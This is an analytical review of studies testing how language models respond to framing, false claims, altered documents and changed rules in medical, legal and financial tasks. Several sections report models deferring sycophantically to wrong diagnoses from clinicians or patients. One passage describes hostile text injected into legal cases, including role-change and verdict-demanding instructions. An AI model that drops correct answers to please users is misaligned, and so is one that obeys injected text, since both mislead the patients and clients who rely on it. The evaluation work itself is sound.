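| | Chun and Elkins | Hwang and colleagues | Zhang, Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Loans, triage, grade appeals | Dilemmas, triage, court cases, duties | Whether to take a risky step |
| Rule that settles the case | In the prompt | None in the prompt | None in the prompt |
| Comparison | Emotional text with neutral text | Framed case with original | Chance of success with chance of failure |
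| Answers | Two | Two | Yes, no, uncertain |
| Main models | Eight, from 7B models to GPT-5 Mini | Three of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Seven, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Changed decisions | 2.9% | 22% to 32% | 32.4% |
| Change without a frame | Not separated out | 11% to 23% (reworded) | 7.1% (repeated) |

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason these results differ. Chun and Elkins found almost no effect in Llama-3-8B and only a slight shift against applicants in Mistral-7B, while Hwang and colleagues found large effects in models closely related to both. Greater size does not protect a model either, since Llama-3.1-70B changed its choice in 86.1% of the FRAGILE comparisons.

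The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. If the gain-loss study had not counted "uncertain" as a separate answer, it would have reported a reversal rate of 0.63% and might have seemed to support Chun and Elkins. That would have been misleading, because a patient told "no" instead of "I can't say" has received different advice. The choice of metric can't explain the gap with FRAGILE, which also counts changes between two options.

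The most plausible explanation is the presence of a rule. If the credit score is 672 and the minimum is 680, the decision takes one comparison, and the story is irrelevant. When no rule settles the matter, the model has to weigh several considerations, and framing can change how much each one counts. The triage messages whose tone changed GPT-4o's recommendations also came without a decision rule. Chun and Elkins found weak evidence of the same pattern in three deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The overall shift was small, but in the scenario that asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", emotional stories raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so that increase could be chance.

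The kind of frame probably matters as well. In FRAGILE, vivid wording is the frame closest to an emotional story, and it had no more effect than plain rewording even without a rule. Emotion may have a weak effect, and emphasis on a value or on the chance of failure a strong one. The studies can't separate the effect of the kind of frame from the effect of having a rule, because none of them applied the same frame with and without a rule.

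Chun and Elkins's comparison also differs in using neutral text as the baseline. If adding any paragraph makes a model perform worse, as adding the gibberish did, the effect would appear in both versions and the comparison would not detect it. Their result shows that emotional text is no worse than neutral text of the same length. Showing that either is harmless would require a third version with no added text.

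An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving the same models a large set of loan files, each in three forms: with a minimum credit score, with a vague rule such as "a satisfactory credit history", and with no rule. Each form would appear unedited, reworded, with neutral text added, with a hardship story, with a value frame, and with the chance of repayment stated as either a gain or a loss. Half the runs would offer two answers, and half would also offer "uncertain". Repeating each version would show how much the answers vary by chance. Loan officers would read the same files, because without a rule some hardship might be a legitimate reason to decide differently.

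If rules keep decisions stable, the value and gain-loss frames should change few decisions when there is a numerical minimum and many more when there is none. If the kind of frame matters instead, the hardship story should change few decisions in all three forms, and the value frame should change decisions even when the prompt includes the minimum. Distinguishing a 10% flip rate from a 7% noise floor with 80% power would take roughly 1,350 independent pairs per condition. These pairs would have to come from different files, because rerunning nine scenarios doesn't produce independent pairs.

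## Experiments that add false claims or corrupt the data

A model should ignore gibberish, which has no bearing on a case, but false claims are harder to handle because they look like real information. Patients repeat myths about vaccines, colleagues suggest wrong diagnoses, legal databases return regulations that are no longer in force, and scanners misread figures. A model that ignored everything from these sources would also miss correct laboratory results and sound second opinions. Experiments with false input therefore have to distinguish proper use of new evidence from undue deference, which several of them fail to do.

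### False health claims with a warning attached

The separation is easiest when the prompt labels the claim as unsupported, because the model then has no reason to rely on it. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (July 2026) tested four small models this way on 100 items from each of three sets: biomedical research questions, questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and tweets that the model had to classify by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines. One edit put a false health claim and a disclaimer before the question. Another replaced medical terms with everyday words.

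| Model | Unedited | False claim | Everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (July 2024) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (April 2025) | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |

The false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and the everyday words lowered it by 1.4. The abstract gives flip rates of 9% to 38% for the false claims, although Llama 3.1-8B's rate was 5% on one of the three sets.

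Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano show why a reader needs both measures. Each changed about 19.5% of its answers, or roughly 58 of 300, but Qwen2.5-7B had a net loss of 18 correct answers and GPT-4.1-nano a net loss of 24. The researchers infer that GPT-4.1-nano abandoned more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often swapped one wrong answer for another. They may be right, but the two measures don't establish it. The scores would be the same if neither model had swapped one wrong answer for another, with Qwen2.5-7B losing 38 correct answers and gaining 20, and GPT-4.1-nano losing 41 and gaining 17. Testing the inference requires counting how many of each model's answers changed from correct to wrong and how many from wrong to correct.

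Neither loss appears to be due to chance. Even under the least favourable assumption, that all 58 changes were between right and wrong answers, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and less than 0.01 for GPT-4.1-nano.

It is less clear whether the models treated the claims as true. The largest losses came from the tweets, where Qwen2.5-7B fell by 19 points. In one example, the false claim was that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine, and the tweet welcomed promising vaccine news. With the claim added, all four models stopped labelling the tweet as favourable. They may have confused the claim with the text they were supposed to classify, which is a different error from accepting the claim. Without the tweets, the average loss is about 4.6 points. Some of that could come from the extra text alone, since meaningless text can also change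 answers and the study did not test a true or neutral sentence in the same place.

Substituting everyday words lowered accuracy only slightly on average, but it could still make models get a particular question wrong. In a case about a lupus patient with a blood clot, two of the four models stopped answering correctly after the edit replaced the names of blood tests. The researchers suggest that the models could no longer match the terms in the question with those in the answer options.

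### A wrong opinion from a doctor

Few users warn a model that their mistaken belief might be wrong, and some attribute the belief to an authority. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) told models that other physicians, described as either experts or novices, had "ruled out" the correct answer to an exam question or thought that it "might not be" correct. The eight models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, and three models with 8 billion parameters.

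Accuracy fell most when the wrong opinion had a firm tone, and it fell more when the opinion came from experts than from novices. The stronger commercial models were more accurate without the opinion but lost more accuracy when they received it, and GPT-4o lost the most. The small Llama-based models' accuracy barely changed and sometimes improved.

The wording of the prompts weakens these findings. They ended with an instruction to choose the correct answer "accordingly", so a model that followed the physicians was also following an instruction. The wording could also point to the right answer. One question asked which drug was *not* a likely cause of a patient's symptoms, and the prompt said that experts had ruled out bromocriptine, which was the correct choice. Llama 3 chose it, but then wrote that the experts' opinion meant it should find another option. The supplement also labels the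 "ruled out" prompts as hedged and the "might not be" prompts as definitive, the reverse of the main text. If the analysis made the same mistake, the finding about tone would be reversed.

In a newer experiment, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026), the prompts did not instruct the models to obey. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı wrote 200 cases in Turkish, half of them with images, and tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026 with the optional reasoning modes off. Without a hint, the models got between 53.5% and 65.0% of the cases right. When the prompt added that a specialist had called the finding "consistent with" a particular wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%. The odds that a model accepted the wrong diagnosis were about 2.9 times as high as when the same suggestion came without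 a named source.

After the specialist's hint, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a clinic could not use it to decide which answers to check.

### When changing the answer is reasonable

The fall in accuracy does not by itself prove undue deference, because a specialist's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives diagnosis A a 65% chance and diagnosis B a 35% chance, and a radiologist then names B. If radiologists name B in 80% of the cases that really are B and in 10% of those that are A, the chance of B rises to

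0.35 × 0.8 / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

The model should switch. If the opinion came from a neighbour who was equally likely to name B in either case, the chance would stay at 35% and the model should keep A. In the radiology experiment the specialist was always wrong, so a model that followed this sensible policy would have lost marks. The wrong diagnoses were also plausible alternatives, so the statement that the finding was "consistent with" one of them was often true.

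*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test because it varies both who gives the advice and whether it is right, across 1,035 cases. Each model received the clinical findings over several turns and gave a diagnosis without seeing answer options. It then received the same wrong diagnosis, attributed to either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training, and had to reconsider. The table gives accuracy on the 600 exam cases.

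| Model | No advice | Neighbours' advice | Clinicians' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.3% | 52.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.2% | 60.3% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 37.7% | 17.5% |
| Med42-70B | 56.4% | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Med42-8B | 48.8% | 42.2% | 7.7% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B date from August 2025, and the Med42 models from 2024. All seven models gave more weight to claims from clinicians than to claims from neighbours, as they should. The prompt for the first column did not mention abstaining, but the prompts for the other two allowed it, so the small drops in accuracy when the claim came from a neighbour may partly reflect models declining to answer.

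The wording of the two kinds of advice also differed in other ways. Across all 1,035 cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was about 14 points lower after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours'. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, the gap shrank to 6.9 points, so about half of the original gap came from something other than the clinicians' authority.

In another experiment, the prompt said that a panel of five clinicians was split between the right diagnosis and the wrong one. Accuracy rose with the number who backed the right diagnosis, even when the majority stayed the same. The models were therefore responding to how many clinicians held each opinion, but a prompt that describes a divided panel also names the correct disease, which helps when there are no answer options.

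The medical models' drops in accuracy are hard to defend as good use of evidence. Med42-8B's accuracy on the exam cases fell to 7.7%, so it deferred to the clinicians almost regardless of the findings. A model that repeats what the clinician already thinks would be of little use to a hospital as a second opinion.

Tests that use a patient's belief are stricter when the patient adds no findings. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. The nine models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models of two leading chat services in October 2026. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one, models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

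Some patients claimed to have a disease that does not exist. Gemma-3-27B adopted it as the leading diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Sonnet 5. However, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of those conversations, usually to one that the patient had not named. Patients who only voiced doubt also changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who argued for a particular disease. Much of the instability is therefore a reaction to disagreement itself, which a test would miss if it counted only how often a model adopts the patient's belief.

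Medical training may help a model resist mistaken claims from patients more than those from clinicians. MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis for 48.3% of the patients with a nearly correct belief, compared with 79.2% for Gemma-3-27B, which shares its base model. But MedGemma-27B lost more than half its accuracy when given clinicians' claims in Fang and colleagues' experiment. A hospital that tested it only on patients' mistakes could overestimate its resistance to false claims.

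### Missing clinical findings

Real patient records also have gaps. Lim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from each question, such as the patient's age and occupation, the history of the complaint, the physical examination or the laboratory results. Accuracy fell most without the examination or laboratory results on standard exam questions, and without the history on a harder set. It fell more sharply for the commercial models than for the small open ones.

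That sharper fall is not clearly a weakness, because a model that loses no accuracy when the laboratory results are removed was probably not using them. Removing a decisive result can also leave a question with no single right answer, as deleting the name of a disease did in Joshi's experiment. The models had to choose an option anyway, so the scores show which findings were useful, but not whether a model would have identified the missing result and requested it, which a clinic would need to know.

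### Altered legal documents

The problem is harder in law because the text itself is often the evidence. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The models answered them with no documents, with the two acts, and with altered versions of the acts. The prompt warned that the texts might be incomplete or misleading. For comparison, the models also answered medical exam questions with no passage, with a helpful background passage, and with an altered one.

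| Model | Law: none / correct / altered | Medicine: none / helpful / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.7% / 79.8% / 17.7% | 64.1% / 67.1% / 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% / 86.1% / 20.3% | 67.3% / 68.1% / 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% / 68.0% / 31.8% | 62.6% / 63.7% / 11.9% |
| Mistral-3-14B | 53.4% / 87.3% / 19.5% | 67.6% / 68.8% / 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9% / 88.4% / 13.7% | 80.7% / 82.9% / 51.5% |
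| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% / 92.5% / 13.4% | 84.1% / 86.4% / 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% / 97.5% / 14.0% | 86.9% / 89.7% / 18.8% |

The correct documents raised legal accuracy by 21 to 36 points, which explains why legal tools supply them. With altered documents, GPT-OSS-120B scored 13.4%, lower than Qwen3-8B and far lower than Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1 dates from July 2024 and most of the other models from 2025. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models, and reasoning models in particular, are worse at resisting false authority.

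The medical results don't fit that conclusion, since the two GPT-OSS models held up much better there than the others. The legal results have another explanation. In one example, the question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the old rules for saithe but not for herring. The altered version appears to cover both fish, and anyone who reads it carefully will say so. The answer key still follows the real law, so that answer is marked wrong. Across the seven models, accuracy with the correct documents correlates at −0.89 with accuracy with the altered ones, although Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the correlation.

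To resist the altered text, a model would have to recall the real regulation and use it instead of the document provided, but lawyers generally want models to rely on the document. A better test would give the model a way to detect the alteration, such as a second copy from an official source or a date that contradicts the rest of the text. The medical test comes closer because it changes only the background passage and leaves the patient's details intact. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 86.9% with no passage to 18.8% with an altered one, which is better evidence of undue reliance on the supplied text than anything in the legal results.

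The study's index of resistance to false citations adds to the confusion. With accuracy KG on correct documents and KC on altered ones, the index is

CSI = 1 − (KG − KC) / (1 − KC) = (1 − KG) / (1 − KC)

In its simplified form, the index is the error rate with correct documents divided by the error rate with altered ones. A higher index is supposed to mean more resistance, but a model can also raise it by answering more questions wrong when the documents are correct. Llama-3.1-8B scores 46.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 8.7%, largely because Llama gets 32% of the questions wrong with correct documents. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered half of the altered cases correctly, its index would still have been only 5%.

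When Molfetta and colleagues gave models the correct documents, GPT-OSS-120B got 92.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.8% right on questions where a later act replaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it. These results contradict their further claim that current models lack the logic to tell whether a provision is still in force. The practical danger is that a model that reads documents well will also apply an outdated or faulty one.

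### Uncorrected premises in three fields

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) compares health, finance and law more directly. Each of its 400 prompts states a falsehood as common knowledge and then asks a question. An answer passes if a reader would learn from it that the premise was false. The six models tested were GPT-5, two GPT-OSS models and three Qwen3 models, all from 2025.

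| | Health | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, basic questions | 79.5% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| All models, advanced questions | 64.7% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5, basic questions | 90% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5, advanced questions | 87% | 82% | 92% |

Finance has the highest average and the widest gap between basic and advanced questions. These differences are weak evidence about the fields themselves, because the questions came from different kinds of sources: checked health claims, finance textbooks and an online legal forum. Each finance and law figure is also based on only 50 questions per model, so GPT-5's 82% and 92% on advanced questions represent 41 and 46 correct answers.

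Models are much more likely to correct a false premise when the question depends on it. One prompt contains the false claim that cash is the least liquid asset, followed by a question about why advisers recommend keeping an emergency fund in cash. All six models corrected the claim, and it would be hard to answer the question without doing so. Another prompt wrongly describes the ratio of cash to revenue as a common measure of solvency, followed by a question about what a high ratio of debt to equity indicates. None of the six models corrected this error, which a model can ignore and still answer the question.

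Leaving a false premise uncorrected is a shortcoming in a tool for the public, but a milder one than giving wrong advice because of it. Szelestey and colleagues found little sign of such wrong advice from Qwen3-30B, the only model they checked for it. Its answers contained an average of 7.70 correct facts with the false premise and 7.65 without it.

The ranking of the models depends on how the study treats unusable answers. When these counted as failures, GPT-5 led with 90.2% and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 73.3%. Szelestey and colleagues then removed every question to which any model had given an unusable reply, leaving 225 of the 400. On these, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 94.7% and overtook GPT-5, which scored 91.4%. But Qwen3-Next-80B had failed to give a usable reply to 94 questions, while GPT-5 had always given one, so the first ranking is more useful to someone who needs an answer.

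### Corrupted financial tables

In finance, errors are often in the data rather than in what the user says. In V-FiLLM, Larsen and colleagues use tables about invented companies. They compute each answer from a tree of arithmetic operations and corrupt only the cells that the tree doesn't use. Their program records the company, year, unit and type of quantity for each cell, so it can reject random trees that make no sense, such as one that multiplies a year by a sum of money.

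A small invented table, in millions of dollars, shows how this works.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 500 |
| Cost of goods sold | 250 | 290 |
| Cash | 60 | 75 |

The question is how fast gross profit grew. The tree subtracts the cost of goods sold from revenue in each year to get 150 and 210, then computes (210 − 150) / 150 = 40%. It never uses the cash figures, so the answer is still 40% if the program blanks one of them or replaces it with "ERROR".

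Larsen and colleagues applied such edits to tidy, simplified statements and to tables in the style of a 10-Q, the quarterly report that American public companies file. They describe the 10-Q-style tables as synthetic in their methods section but as real in their results section. The accompanying table shows accuracy for two recent open models, Gemma-31B and DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

| Edit | Gemma: filings | DeepSeek: filings | Gemma: simplified | DeepSeek: simplified |
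|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Blank cells | 78% | 72% | 59% | 44% |
| Absurd values | 82% | 70% | 54% | 42% |
| Scanning errors | 82% | 76% | 72% | 53% |
| Rows from other companies | 85% | 78% | 58% | 44% |
| Irrelevant text | 82% | 79% | 77% | 65% |
| Changed units or scale | 3% | 22% | 57% | 38% |
| All combined | 26% | 17% | 48% | 43% |

With all but the last two edits, Gemma-31B's accuracy on the filings fell from 98.4% to between 78% and 85%. These falls may be overstated, because the clean scores come from 250 questions and each of the others from 100, and the smaller sets may have contained a larger share of questions with many steps. In a separate test on clean filings, Gemma-31B correctly answered 98% to 100% of questions with one or two steps, but only 70% to 72% of those with three or four. If questions with zero to four steps had been equally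 common, its clean score would have been about 88% rather than 98.4%. Measuring how much of the fall came from the edits would require clean scores on the same 100 questions.

The conclusion about scanning errors does not match the table either. Larsen and colleagues write that these errors, such as a 5 read as an S, are harder for models than missing or irrelevant data. Blank cells did more damage than scanning errors in all four columns. Irrelevant text did less damage in three columns and the same in the fourth, so the table supports only the comparison with irrelevant data. The scanning-error edit also leaves every figure needed to answer the question unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test the error an analyst should fear, a misread digit in the revenue line.

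### Whether 3.0% is a model failure

Gemma-31B's 3.0% is the lowest score in the table and needs the most careful interpretation. Larsen and colleagues take it as proof that the model reads numbers without checking the unit labels. But their description of the edits doesn't define the change of units or scale, or explain how they set the correct answer afterwards.

In the small table above, gross profit in 2024 was 210 million dollars. If an edit changes the heading from millions to thousands but leaves the numbers alone, the table now gives a gross profit of 210,000 dollars, and a model that reports this has read it correctly. If the answer key still lists 210 million, the test will mark the model wrong for using the new evidence. If the edit also multiplies every number by 1,000, the profit is unchanged, but a script that compares only the digits might reject "210,000 thousand".

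Larsen and colleagues say they edited only table cells that the question doesn't use. If that includes the unit edit, the correct answer stays the same and the 3.0% score is a real failure. In that case, though, it is strange that relabelling the unused cells did so much more harm than filling them with absurd values, which left Gemma-31B at 82%.

Other results also suggest a problem with the test. Gemma-31B did better than DeepSeek-v4-Flash under every other edit but much worse under this one, although the paper states that Gemma-31B won every comparison. Gemma-31B scored 26% on the filings when all the edits were combined, so adding more noise appears to have raised its score. The possible questions also include growth rates and ratios, which don't change when every amount is rescaled equally, so a model that ignored the units should still have got those right.

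The 3.0% can't support a conclusion about the model until someone publishes the edited tables with the expected answers. Excluding that edit and the combined one, Gemma-31B averages 81.8% on the noisy filings and DeepSeek-v4-Flash averages 75%.

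## Experiments in which the right answer changes

A program that tells every patient to stay at home passes any invariance test, because its answer never changes. Detecting this failure requires editing a fact or rule in a way that changes the correct answer, then scoring the program against an answer key for the edited version.

### A threshold in a drug statute

Article 347 of China's criminal code sets the sentence for selling methamphetamine partly by weight. In the simplified version that Chen and colleagues encoded for a computer, a sale of less than 10 grams without serious circumstances brings up to 3 years in prison. A sale of 10 to 50 grams brings at least 7 years, and a larger sale brings 15 years in prison, life imprisonment or the death penalty.

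Suppose the original case is a sale of 9 grams with no serious circumstance, and two programs correctly answer "up to 3 years". The constant program never changes its answer. The weight-triggered program switches to "at least 7 years" whenever the weight differs from the original.

| Edit | Correct sentence | Constant program | Weight-triggered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's home town added | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |
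| 9 grams becomes 8 | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years | At least 7 years |
| 9 grams becomes 11 | At least 7 years | Up to 3 years | At least 7 years |
| 9 grams becomes 60 | 15 years, life or death | Up to 3 years | At least 7 years |

The constant program scores 100% for invariance on the two edits that preserve the correct answer, and 0% on the two that change it. The weight-triggered program scores 50% for invariance. It changes its answer after both edits that change the correct answer, but only one of its new answers is right.

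The change from 9 grams to 8 is useful because it alters a number without altering the correct prison sentence. Without this test, a model that changed its answer whenever the number changed would appear to apply the threshold correctly. The change to 11 grams is more informative than the change to 60, because a model could give a longer sentence for 60 grams by associating more drugs with more prison time, even if it couldn't identify the threshold.

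A tester can also change the statute and keep the facts of the case the same. If the threshold drops from 10 grams to 5, a person who sold 9 grams now faces at least 7 years. A model that answers from its memory of the real code instead of the supplied text will still give the old answer of 3 years.

### Both kinds of edit in Chinese criminal law

Chen and colleagues built their May 2026 evaluation around two kinds of edit. Label-preserving edits change the wording, the defendant's wealth or education, or the level of the court, or add an irrelevant expert opinion. Label-changing edits alter the conduct, amount, harm or intent, or add a condition such as self-defence or surrender. The 8,000 paired cases cover crimes such as bribery, drug offences and traffic accidents.

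The team tested GPT-5.2, which was about a year old in December 2026. They compared it with their own system, LexGuard, which uses GPT-5.2 to read the case and a logic solver to check the statutes. They tested stability separately, by adding hostile text to cases without changing the correct answer.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with worked examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing edits: change alignment | 74.3% | 73.6% | 83.5% |
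| Label-changing edits: new statutes exactly right | 69.1% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Hostile text: answer unchanged | 5.7% | 7.4% | 26.0% |
| Hostile text: correct answers that turned wrong | 56.3% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Hostile text: right both before and after | 0.8% | 2.4% | 15.7% |

After a material change, GPT-5.2 failed to name the right set of statutes in about three out of ten cases. The paper defines change alignment both as how often the answer changes and as an average score on the edited cases, so the share of exactly right answers is easier to interpret.

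Scoring by statute also misses some errors. Article 347 sets all the penalties in the drug example, so a model that overlooked the change from 9 grams to 11 would still name the right article. The published breakdown by type of edit, which covers only 296 cases, includes 18 changes of amount, and the team marks only half of them as changing the applicable statutes. The breakdown also lists 29 edits as "noise" but marks more than half of them as changing the correct answer, probably because one case can combine several edits.

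### What the logic solver adds

LexGuard has GPT-5.2 read each case as a prosecutor and again as a defence lawyer, listing the facts and candidate statutes for each side. A solver then discards every statute whose formal conditions the facts don't meet. For drug sentences, it checks the rules from most to least severe and stops at the first one that fits. For a 9-gram sale, it rejects the rules for large and medium amounts before reaching the 3-year limit. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the system tries again. Each case takes about ten model calls and 107 seconds, and costs about eight cents.

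On the label-changing edits, LexGuard got the new statutes exactly right 7.9 points more often than GPT-5.2 alone. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the solver, because Chen and colleagues removed LexGuard's components one at a time only on unedited court records. They measured those results with F1, which combines the share of named statutes that apply with the share of applicable statutes that the system names. For statutes that define specific crimes, the full system scored 79.0%, the system without the solver 61.0%, and GPT-5.2 alone 69.9%. The solver therefore raised LexGuard's score by 18 points, but about half of that increase made up for the loss caused by the other added steps.

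The gain was larger when the model had to choose among similar crimes, such as theft and fraud, or robbery and extortion. GPT-5.2 picked exactly the right statutes from such a group in 58.6% of the cases where at least one applied, and LexGuard did so in 88.7%. Most of GPT-5.2's errors in these cases were omissions.

A solver can only check the facts it receives. In the team's own demonstration, a man had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine. According to the judgment, he was arrested, and he had earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. GPT-5.2 reported that he had turned himself in and had several previous convictions, neither of which was in the judgment. The solver's logic was valid, but it used these facts to confirm that the article on repeat offenders applied, which calls for a heavier punishment, and to accept the surrender as a ground for leniency. One of the extraction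 prompts instructs the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing, which invites this kind of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extraction errors can spread through the whole system.

### Why so few answers survived the hostile text

The 5.7% invariance was measured on attacks, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 handles an ordinary paraphrase. The attacks added text that cited a fabricated authority, demanded a particular verdict, told the model to take on another role, or imitated the format of the expected output. The test is relevant to any court or law firm that lets outsiders submit documents.

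The scoring is also strict, because adding or dropping even one statute counts as a change, and cases in the two collections of court records average 4.5 and 5.3 applicable statutes. The team doesn't report how often the set of statutes changes when GPT-5.2 is given the identical case twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Few answers were right to begin with, which makes the other rates hard to interpret. If GPT-5.2 lost 56.3% of its correct answers and ended with 0.8% of cases right both times, it must have started with about 1.9% exactly right. The same calculation gives about 31% for LexGuard. Most of LexGuard's advantage in the last row of the table comes from starting with more correct answers, since its rate of loss under attack was only about 6 points lower.

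The detailed results for LexGuard cover groups of 30 to 38 pairs. Before any attack, it was exactly right on only 5% to 11% of cases in these groups. In one group of 38, it got four cases right and the attack turned two of them wrong, so the attack success rate was 50%. The 5% to 11% accuracy is also far below the overall 31%, so the overall scores must include cases that the breakdown leaves out.

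### Changed numbers in tax law

Tax law allows a cleaner test, because a program can compute the new answer after every edit. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) builds on SARA, a set of American tax statutes and invented taxpayer cases that experts had translated into Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. The new version, SARA+, changes numbers and dates in the statutes, amounts in the cases by up to 30%, or both. It also includes cases that are reworded but keep the same numbers.

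Twelve models answered in two ways. In the direct method, the model read the statutes and the case and gave the answer. In the Prolog method, it translated only the facts of the case into Prolog, and a Prolog program applied the rules. The table gives averages across the twelve models. The edited version changes both the statute and the case, except in the last row, where it changes only the wording of the case.

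| Task | Direct: original / edited | Prolog: original / edited |
|---|---|---|
| State the exact tax | 58% / 50% | 83% / 80% |
| Yes or no, with calculation | 93% / 78% | 94% / 92% |
| Yes or no, no calculation | 89% / 88% | 79% / 79% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy when models stated the tax directly, while changing the wording had little effect. With new numbers, GPT-5.2 fell from 73% to 62% when answering directly, but only from 88% to 85% with Prolog. GPT-4o, a much older model, got 10% of the original cases right when answering directly and 82% with Prolog. On questions that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, direct answers were about ten points more accurate than Prolog. A tax office could therefore reasonably use Prolog for calculations and direct answers for questions like these.

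Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that language models are more reliable as translators than as legal reasoners. The comparison favours that conclusion, because the Prolog method used rules that people had already coded. When the researchers changed a threshold in the statute, they made the same change in the program, so the model never had to detect it. The program also produced the answer key. Much of the Prolog method's stability under changed rules therefore came from the experiment's design.

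A fairer test would make the model translate the statute as well. In an earlier experiment that Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarise, GPT-5 did this for questions about the amount of tax. It got 53% right and 13% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. When it answered directly, it got 76% right and 24% wrong. Translation could still be better for a tax adviser, because a person can take over the unanswered questions, while a wrong figure may go straight onto a tax return.

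Part of the 15-point fall on yes-or-no questions may have occurred because the new questions were harder. To create false statements about the edited cases, the researchers raised or lowered the correct tax by 1% to 5%. If the right amount is $14,000, a false statement might give $14,420, and a model that makes a small error could accept it. The original false statements didn't follow this rule. When only the statutes changed, all twelve models scored between 80% and 85%, although their original scores had ranged from 80% to 99%. Their scores were probably so close together because many of the models failed the same questions.

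The task of stating the exact tax avoids this problem because it includes no proposed figure. Accuracy on it fell by an average of about 9 points, which is better evidence that new numbers cause errors. The researchers attribute much of the fall to contamination.

### Contracts that favour the other side

A model can also reach the right answer without using the evidence. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested for this with three real contracts from court files. The researchers hid one clause in each contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. In one contract, a booking agency keeps its commission even if a rapper's show doesn't take place, unless the agency was grossly negligent, and the dispute was about a show the rapper cancelled after a fall. The other contracts were a law firm's fee agreement with an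 injured worker and a supply agreement for plastic bottles.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right outcome 88% of the time, compared with 55% for lay readers and 59% for lawyers. When the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the opposite party but kept the same question and options, the models' accuracy fell to 60%. Their accuracy was 68% when they were given only the contract's title and the question.

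Guessing would give 25%, so the models could do much of the task from general knowledge of how such deals usually work. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that this accounts for about two-thirds of the models' success, which fits a simple calculation:

(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) ≈ 68%

The average combines very different results for the three contracts. For the fee agreement and the bottle contract, the models were at least as accurate without the contract as with it. For the rapper's booking, accuracy fell almost to chance when the contract was removed. That contract has another clause saying that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission", which nearly states the answer. The original scores on the fee agreement and the bottle contract are therefore no evidence that the models used the text.

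The score on the rewritten contracts is harder to interpret. Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate", meaning that they chose the usual terms even when the document pointed to different ones. But the paper doesn't list the correct option for each rewritten contract. Nobody signed those contracts, so, unlike the originals, they have no real hidden clause to check the answers against.

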